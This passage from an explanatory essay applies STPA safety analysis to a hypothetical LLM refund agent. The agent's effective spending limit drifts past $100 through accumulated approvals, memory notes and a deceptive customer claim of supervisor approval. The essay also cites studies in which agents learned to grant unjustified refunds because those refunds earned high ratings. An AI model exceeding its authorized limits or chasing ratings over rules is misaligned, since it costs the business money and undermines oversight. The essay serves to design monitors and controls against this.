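In the fixed-law model, the rule at noon is the one the shop tested before launch, so the analyst looks for contexts in which that rule pays $140. The agent had the correct amount and the $100 limit was in its context, so the cause probably lies in how it interpreted something else. Most likely, it formed a false belief by taking three approvals of particular claims as permission for a whole class of them, such as broken goods up to $150. It then applied its unchanged rule of paying what a person has authorized. In the handbook's terms, the controller misinterpreted correct feedback.

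The same belief could arise in other ways. A customer could write that a supervisor has already agreed to the refund. The harness could compact the morning into a summary that describes three decisions as a policy. Or the agent could have no way to find out which claim an approval covers, which is the flaw in the escalation tool.

These scenarios are reasons to check what enters the context. The tool could return "approved for claim 1042 only", and the harness could mark customer text so that the agent doesn't mistake it for a staff decision.

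The shop could also limit what stays in the context, or reset it after each claim. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this remedy in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and gave seven models a new request along with the history. On average, 71.8% of the responses were unsafe, typically because the agent repeated whatever had earned good feedback before. None of the models gave an unsafe response without the history. Telling the models to treat the memories as references and decide independently reduced the average only to 51.4%.

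The researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, so the percentages don't predict how a real shop's agent would behave. The difference between the two remedies is more informative, since removing the history worked completely and adding a warning worked partly. A reset also removes useful information, so the shop would want to reset only between claims and keep the full conversation about each one.

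### How many contexts a test would have to cover

Another remedy is to test the agent across many contexts instead of only an empty one. Suppose that by late afternoon the context holds 50 past cases, and that each is one of three kinds: a routine refund, an exception that the supervisor approved, or an exception that the supervisor refused. The number of possible ordered histories is

3⁵⁰ ≈ 7 × 10²³

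Testing a million of these histories per second would take about 23 billion years, and the count of histories leaves out the wording of the requests, the amounts, and everything else in a real conversation. The shop's thousand tests before launch all started from an empty context, so they covered only the history with no past cases.

The shop can reduce the number by assuming that the agent is affected only by how many cases of each kind it has seen, not by their order. That leaves 1,326 combinations, which a tester could cover in an afternoon. But the assumption is probably false, because the order of examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answers. The toy agent, which only checks whether there are three approvals and how large they were, would need far fewer tests, but nobody can confirm from the weights that a real agent is this simple.

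Sampling gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't need the assumption. The shop could collect contexts at random from real days and give the agent a $140 claim in a copy of each. If the agent never pays in *n* trials, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent would pay in fewer than about 3/*n* of such trials, or about 1% when *n* is 300. This is the rule of three, which *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) uses to estimate how often an agent will meet a situation that is new to it.

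The guarantee covers only days like the ones sampled. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to 30 approved exceptions in one morning, the agent's context may be unlike any in the sample.

### Loss scenarios in the shifting-law model

Under the shifting-law model, UCA-1 occurred because the agent's effective limit moved from $100 to about $150. In the handbook this is a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time, and in Thomas's list it is an incorrect adaptation.

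The analyst can measure an effective limit without looking inside the model. The harness copies the current context, disconnects the payment tool, and gives the agent claims that differ only in amount, from $90 to $200 in steps of $10. With ten runs at each amount, this takes 120 queries. The effective limit is roughly the amount at which the agent goes from usually paying to usually escalating. The toy agent would switch at exactly $150, but a real agent might escalate some claims for $130 and pay others for $170. It might also have different limits for kettles and shoes.

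The remedies come from how engineers manage adaptive controllers. One is to limit adaptation. For example, the harness could keep at most two approved exceptions in the context, which would hold the toy agent's limit at $100 all day. An analyst using the fixed-law model might install the same software and call it a restriction on the state. To choose the number of exceptions, the fixed-law analyst would ask which contexts are dangerous, while the shifting-law analyst would ask how far each approval moves the agent's limit.

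Change control is harder to think of under the fixed-law model. Nobody proposed the move to $150, so an ordinary change procedure would not cover it. The shop could instead treat any measured move of more than $10 as a change proposed by an employee. The supervisor would then either change the instructions to adopt the new limit, or reject it and have the harness restore an earlier context. Adopting it might be sensible, since three approvals in a row suggest that $100 is too low for goods that arrive broken. An analyst who has already labeled the agent's belief as false is less likely to consider adopting the new limit.

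The last remedy is to repeat the verification while the agent is in use. An experiment by Shao and colleagues shows why it matters how often this is done. They simulated 100 rounds between customers and a service agent with a memory, and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund sometime after round 50 and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. The experiment resembles the story about glowing reviews that Amla retells.

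This agent would have passed a check at round 50 and could then have made bad decisions for up to ten rounds. This was one agent in one simulated job, so the result doesn't establish that memory usually causes sudden changes. But if a shop handles 40 requests an hour and checks its agent hourly, the agent might handle 40 requests under a rule that nobody has tested.

### A drift test with 20 cases

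Measuring the limit detects only one kind of change. A broader check is to replay a fixed set of requests and count how many decisions differ from those the agent made at launch.

The shop first chooses 20 cases and runs each several times in the starting context, recording the most common decision. Later in the day, the harness makes 20 copies of the agent's current context and gives each copy one case. Using copies keeps the test out of the agent's experience, and using a separate copy for each case keeps the cases from influencing each other. The payment tool is disconnected throughout. Because the cases are fixed, a changed decision can't be due to a change in customers' requests.

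Randomness in the model's output will change some decisions anyway. Suppose that it flips each answer with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* changes is then

*P*(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 20. This gives 35.8% for no changes, 37.7% for one and 18.9% for two. Three or more changes occur by chance about 7.5% of the time.

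An alarm at three changes would therefore be tolerable for a test that runs once. If the shop ran it eight times a day, there would be at least one false alarm on about 47% of days, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold to four changes reduces this to about 12% of days. The harness could instead repeat the test whenever it finds at least three changes, and raise the alarm only if the second run also does. That reduces false alarms to about 4.5% of days, as long as the two runs are independent. They won't be if one of the recorded launch decisions was a fluke, because both runs will count it as a change, so the shop should run each case several times at the start.

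Whether the test detects real drift depends mostly on which cases it includes. Suppose the agent now pays everything up to $150, and six of the 20 cases are claims between $100 and $150 that it used to escalate. All six decisions change, and the alarm goes off. If only two cases are in that range, the alarm goes off only if at least one of the other 18 decisions also flips by chance, which happens about 60% of the time. If none are, the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the drift. The shop should put many cases near the limit, but it also needs some on other matters, such as late returns, in case the approvals changed the agent's behavior there too.

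This test is useful under both models. Under the shifting-law model, it verifies the current law. Under the fixed-law model, it checks one more of the 7 × 10²³ contexts, and that one is worth testing because the agent will handle its next request in it.

### The note-writer as a second controller

The analysis so far leaves out the note-writing program, which runs overnight and determines what the agent will read the next morning. An analyst could draw the program as storage between one day's context and the next, which fits the fixed-law model because the notes are part of the state in that model. But storage has no control actions, so the analyst would skip the program in the third step of STPA.

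Leveson and Thomas define a controller as something that makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and it usually supervises whatever it acts on. Influence alone isn't enough, because a temperature signal can make a fan start without controlling it. A program that copied the whole log into the next context would not be a controller by this definition. The shop's note-writer is one, because it selects notes to improve later decisions, receives the results as feedback, and writes text that the harness always loads. The agent therefore controls payments and is itself controlled by the note-writer. In an adaptive controller, the note-writer would be the outer loop.

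As a controller, the note-writer has unsafe control actions of its own.

| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The note-writer takes it | **N-1:** It writes a note that grants a permission no person has given, such as "refunds up to $150 are fine for broken goods". [H-1] |
| The note-writer doesn't take it | **N-2:** It writes no note when the supervisor has ended all exceptions. [H-1] |
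| The note-writer takes it too late | **N-3:** It records the end of exceptions after the harness has loaded the next morning's notes. [H-1] |
| The action lasts too long | **N-4:** It keeps a note in force after the policy that the note describes has expired. [H-1] |

Notes can also cause the opposite hazard. If the program describes a customer as dishonest after one refused claim, the agent may reject that customer's valid claims for months. [H-2]

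The analyst then looks for the causes of N-1. The note-writer may mistake three decisions for a policy, as the agent did, but its feedback is a more serious problem. Suppose it learns from customer ratings. Customers like refunds, so refunds will be linked to success in the log. Once a note leads the agent to escalate less often, the log also contains fewer of the supervisor's refusals, and so even less evidence against the next night's notes.

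*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop over three rounds. The researchers gave agents a memory that mixed correct and misleading records, and added each response to it before the next round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized safe responses that had a drawback for the user. One model, Qwen3-235B, behaved unsafely in 77.1% of 83 tool-using tasks in the first round and 83.1% in the third. With the biased feedback, its rate rose from 74.7% to 90.4%. Most of the unsafe behavior was present from the first round because the researchers had planted misleading records, and the feedback accounted for only six more unsafe tasks in the third. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt made little difference in these tasks.

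The constraints on the note-writer follow from its table. It must not write notes that state limits or permissions. Each note must cite the claims it is based on and include an expiry date. A person must approve any note that would change how the agent handles money. The shop should also repeat the drift test after loading the notes and before opening.

### What each model tends to miss

An analyst who worked through every heading in the handbook would find all these scenarios under either model. In practice, the choice of model affects where an analyst looks first and when the analysis seems finished.

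The fixed-law model encourages people to look for bad inputs, but the three approvals were genuine, and a filter that examined them one at a time would pass them all. Fixing the escalation tool would help, but the agent could still infer from three correctly labeled approvals that the supervisor is lenient. Because the model treats the control law as fixed, it also makes it easy to assign nobody to watch for change and to draw the note-writer as data storage.

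An analyst using the shifting-law model can miss the effect of a single deceptive message. Suppose a customer writes, "Your supervisor approved this by phone," and the agent pays $140. The next customer asks for the same amount without such a message, and the agent escalates. The effective limit is $100 before and after the fraud. The 20 fixed cases show no drift because none of them contains the false statement. Even hourly checks for a moving limit would never find this failure.

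A single number can also hide a change elsewhere, such as in how the agent handles late returns. The harness adds to the context after every request, but an analyst who thinks a test can certify the current law may treat the certificate as valid until the next scheduled check.

### A spending limit outside the model

The shop can prevent H-1 without deciding between the models, by having the payment system refuse certain payments. For each claim, the system records the total refunded so far, *s*, and the amount that a person has approved, *m*, which is zero if there has been no approval. When the agent tries to issue a refund of *p* dollars, the system pays only if

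*s* + *p* ≤ max(100, *m*)

The total on every claim starts at zero. Each payment that passes the check leaves the total at or below $100, or the amount a person approved. So however many payments the agent attempts, the total on an unapproved claim never exceeds $100. If the agent splits a $140 claim into two payments of $70, the first goes through and the second fails because it would bring the total to $140.

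This argument doesn't depend on the agent's rule, so the limit holds under both models, in every context and for every law the agent might reach. This is a good reason to follow Doshi and colleagues' advice to have something independent of the agent enforce such rules.

Products that do this already exist. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made one generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against written rules before allowing it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses almost the same example as the refund shop, a tool that only one named user may operate, for refunds of "$500 or less". But the sample rule permits only amounts below 500, and the gateway blocks whatever no rule permits, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows that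 rules outside the model need tests too. Those tests are easy because the rule has a few inputs and doesn't depend on history.

A cap on each call doesn't prevent split payments, so the rule has to take earlier calls into account, as the shop's does with *s*. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) introduced rules of this kind, called temporal policies. The agent can't see them, and the system logs each decision and the reason for it.

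The shop's guarantee holds only if every payment goes through the check. AWS notes that its own product's enforcement covers only tool traffic routed through the gateway. Only a person may create an approval record, so the agent must not have a tool that writes one. The system also has to recognize duplicate claims. Otherwise, a customer could file two claims for the same broken vase and collect $100 on each, so the shop should keep totals per item sold.

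UCA-1 stays in the analysis even with the limit in place. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to drop a UCA just because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard may fail. Each blocked payment also shows the shop that the agent tried to exceed its authority, so a sudden increase in blocked payments is a sign of drift that the shop can collect without extra work.

The limit prevents only the harm it was written to prevent. Suppose the morning's approvals also led the agent to stop asking for photographs of the damage. Fifty unjustified refunds of $80 would cost the shop $4,000 without violating the limit. A daily cap of $1,500 would stop the agent after 18 of them, but it would also stop valid refunds for the rest of the day, which leads to H-2. The shop still needs the drift test and the constraints on notes to guard against changes like this in the agent's behavior.

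### Moving the decisions into a table

The shop could go further and take most refund decisions away from the model. Vatsa and Eiers propose a way to do this for agents that repeatedly face the same decisions. Simple rules reduce each conversation to a few facts, called a state. From past conversations, the builder estimates the probability of each outcome and the cost of each move. A standard algorithm then finds the lowest-cost move in every state and stores it in a table. While the agent runs, ordinary software looks up the state and makes the stored move. The language model writes only the replies that the table can't supply. Vatsa and Eiers call such an agent a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman, who developed the underlying mathematics.

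The main tests used a benchmark in which agents solve phone problems for simulated customers. In 1,721 training conversations, the agents wrote 18,254 distinct messages, but the solved policy needed only 69 states, and the last 179 conversations added none. On one set of 114 new tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 by itself and 109 with the table. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110 by itself and 112 with the table, and its model calls fell from 16.9 to 0.25 per conversation. Executing the solved policy in software worked better than putting it in the prompt. On another set of 114 tasks, Qwen solved 31 by itself, 69 with the policy as a checklist in its prompt, and 102 when software carried it out.

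For refunds, the state could consist of four facts: whether the claim is above $100, whether the shop has confirmed the damage, whether the return period is still open, and whether the supervisor has approved, refused or not yet considered the claim. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 states, and a tester can check all of them. Other customers' approvals aren't among the four facts, so they can't affect decisions that come from the table. The fixed-law model is true of those decisions, and anyone can read the law.

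Because the algorithm minimizes cost, it can break the $100 rule. Suppose an escalation costs $15 of the supervisor's time, and the supervisor would refuse one in ten claims for $140. Paying without asking then has an expected loss of $14, so the algorithm would pay. Vatsa and Eiers note that a builder can enforce a rule that must always hold by removing the moves that break it. The shop would have to delete "issue a refund" from every state in which the claim is above $100 and unapproved.

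The language model also keeps some influence. When the rules can't interpret a customer's message, the model handles the turn using the whole conversation. In the phone benchmark, the software blocked the model's premature attempts to hand a customer to a human, but only three times per conversation. That limit is reasonable for hand-offs but would make a refund check useless. The rules that interpret the conversation also make mistakes. On training conversations, they correctly judged whether the problem was fixed on 95.7% of turns. The shop should therefore take the supervisor's decision from the payment system's records, not from the conversation.

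The shop may not gain much in other ways. Vatsa and Eiers found no improvement on two retail benchmarks, where the agent already solved most tasks without help. Their best results come from customers simulated by language models, and these may vary less than real customers. They also warn that people who repeatedly deal with a fixed policy could learn to exploit it. The shop's regular customers, for example, might discover that claims for $99 go through without human review.

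A frozen table doesn't learn from such customers. Vatsa and Eiers suggest, as future work, updating the estimates with finished conversations. That would turn the table into an adaptive controller with an outer loop, like the note-writer. The supervisor could compare the old and new tables entry by entry before the new one took effect, which nobody can do with a context.
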